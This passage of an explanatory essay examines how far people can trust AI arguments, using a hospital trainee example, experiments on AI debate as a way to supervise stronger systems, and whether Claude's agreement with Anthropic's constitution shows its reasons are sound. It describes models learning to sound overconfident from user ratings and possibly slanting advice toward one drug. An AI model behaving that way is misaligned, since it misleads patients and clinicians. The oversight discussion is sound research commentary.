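The AI doesn't write the trainee's evaluation, but the two are still unequal. The AI can draw on far more medical text than he will ever read, and it can answer his tenth objection as readily as his first. In the persuasion experiments, AI also made far more claims than a listener could check during the conversation.

An AI's developer can change what millions of people hear by changing the model. DuVall points out that a company could adjust a model's training to favour certain messages. A sales representative who exaggerates misleads only the doctors he visits, and they can check his claims with doctors he hasn't met. But if every doctor in a hospital consults the same AI, their agreement is weak evidence that its advice is sound, and there may be no one whose different opinion would reveal a slant.

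A slant can also develop without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, and users prefer confident recommendations, the model will probably learn to sound confident. Developers have reasons to be accurate, since they can lose customers over dangerous mistakes, but that protects patients best against mistakes people notice. If the system slightly favoured one of two equally good drugs, no patient would have an obvious reason to complain. An auditor might find the preference by submitting the same cases many times with the manufacturers' names swapped.

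### Sorting the premises

Suppose the AI gives the trainee the chief's argument for switching drugs, adding that the patient's kidney function has halved in a week and that two trials found the second drug equally effective in patients with failing kidneys.

A listener can sort the things an AI's argument depends on into those they can verify, those they are taking on trust, and those the AI may have selected.

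| What the argument depends on | How he stands towards it | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function has halved | Can verify | Look at the laboratory results |
| The kidneys clear the current drug | Can verify | Use a reference book |
| The drug is therefore probably building up | Can verify | Follow the reasoning |
| The second drug works equally well in such patients | Takes on trust | Read the two trials |
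| The researchers reported their trials honestly | Takes on trust | Look for independent trials |
| The two trials are typical of the evidence | May be selected | Search for others |
| Nothing else counts against the second drug | May be selected | Check the patient's other medicines |
| Switching is the best remedy | May be selected | Ask about lowering the current dose |

A trainee could confirm every sentence the AI wrote and still overlook the better treatment, because the AI never mentioned lowering the dose.

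Checking the easy parts can also make him too confident. Suppose he has confirmed everything about the kidneys but thinks the second drug is only 80 per cent likely to work equally well. If there is also an independent 10 per cent chance that something else counts against that drug, the probability that it works equally well and nothing else counts against it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. More correct facts about kidneys wouldn't change that figure, though they might make the argument feel stronger. He would do better to spend the time reading the trials.

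He can also ask the AI for the best case against switching. This takes seconds and may bring up the lower dose. But both cases will leave out any relevant fact the system doesn't have.

### Does hearing an opposing AI help?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a formal version of this exercise, called debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

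*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on a narrower point, saw what the AI said, and chose again.

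Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants had a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. In another experiment, several people read the debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote.

| What participants had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
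| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debates were statistically significant. But someone guessing between two statements would be right half the time, and the debate group started well below that, so its score would have risen to about 50 per cent even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. The experiments had about 100 people each on average, so the remaining advantage of 8 points is within the margin of error. The group with a single adviser started at 51 per cent, so guessing could not have raised its score. The weighted vote is better evidence that people learned something true from the debates.

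*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives clearer evidence that debate protects people from being misled. The researchers asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Those with mainstream views switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Among those in this group who were correct to begin with, about 13 per cent went wrong after a debate and 36 per cent after a single adviser. The benefits were smaller for sceptics, although debate made them less overconfident.

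Debate is most useful when nobody knows how far to trust a single adviser. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the adviser was as likely to defend the false answer as the true one. But if the hospital's AI is right nine times in ten on questions like the trainee's, he would do better to follow it than to judge a debate and be right 58 per cent of the time.

AI judges gained less from the debates. When the researchers gave models no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed significance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did no better, and adding members didn't help. In panels of similar models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is another reason not to rely on copies of one model.

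Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Their own debaters were copies of the same model, so neither was likely to expose a mistake they shared. Two copies could argue well about the second drug without either mentioning a trial missing from their training data.

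### When the AI is the listener

A developer can also be the speaker, as when it gives a model reasons to behave a certain way. The model's agreement doesn't by itself show that the reasons are good, because the developer also trains the model and can change it until it no longer disagrees. The developer therefore has more power over the model than the chief has over the trainee, since she can only make it hard for him to disagree.

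Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives its model reasons of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants Claude to have. The company says it hopes for "genuine understanding and, ideally, agreement". It invites Claude to challenge anything in the document and says it wants to know if Claude disagrees after reflection. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often wrote the first version of a passage.

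Anthropic also uses the constitution in training. Claude uses it to write training data and rank possible responses, which can help train later models. A later model's approval of the constitution is therefore partly a result of that training. A separate document also titled *Claude's Constitution*, a set of independent notes on one of Anthropic's models, lists this circularity among the unresolved problems.

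Suppose a model trained on its developer's reasons endorses 98 per cent of the sound ones and 93 per cent of the flawed ones (the figures are invented). The model is then only 1.05 times as likely to endorse a reason if it is sound, but 3.5 times as likely to object if it is flawed. A developer who is 50 per cent confident in a reason should therefore move to 51 per cent if the model endorses it and to 22 per cent if the model objects. Anthropic therefore has more to learn from Claude's disagreement than from its agreement.

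People also get their values from others, and we don't dismiss their opinions for that reason. But a developer has more control over a language model than parents have over a child. Parents can't keep adjusting a child's mind until she gives the answer they want, and she will meet people they didn't choose. A model's agreement with its developer still carries some weight, because the model has learned from many texts the developer didn't write, including criticism of the developer.

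In the web version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges "important asymmetries of information (and of power more generally)" between itself and Claude. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, so Anthropic's approach to safety doesn't depend on Claude's agreement alone. Anthropic also admits some discomfort about asking a model to act in ways its own ethics might oppose.

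Another reason Anthropic wants Claude's agreement is that it thinks merely imposed values are likely to be brittle, while values Claude has examined and endorsed will hold up better under pressure. Researchers can test this prediction by putting the model under pressure. Claude's endorsement may be better evidence about its future behaviour than about the quality of Anthropic's reasons, since a model could steadily hold a mistaken value.

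ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* questions what it means for Claude to "ideally agree", and its writer sees no value in the invitation to agree until Claude shows signs of debating. Debate alone wouldn't give it value, because training also shapes what a model says in debates.

A developer could test whether a model's agreement is evidence that the developer's reasons are good by checking whether the model would also agree with bad ones. It could train one copy of the model on the real document and another on a version with deliberately flawed reasons, then ask each copy whether the reasons it was trained on are convincing. If both agreed equally often, their agreement would be no evidence that the reasons are good. The developer could also show the reasons to people outside the company and to models that weren't trained on them. If any of them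 found a flaw, the developer could check it directly, without first deciding how much to trust whoever found it.
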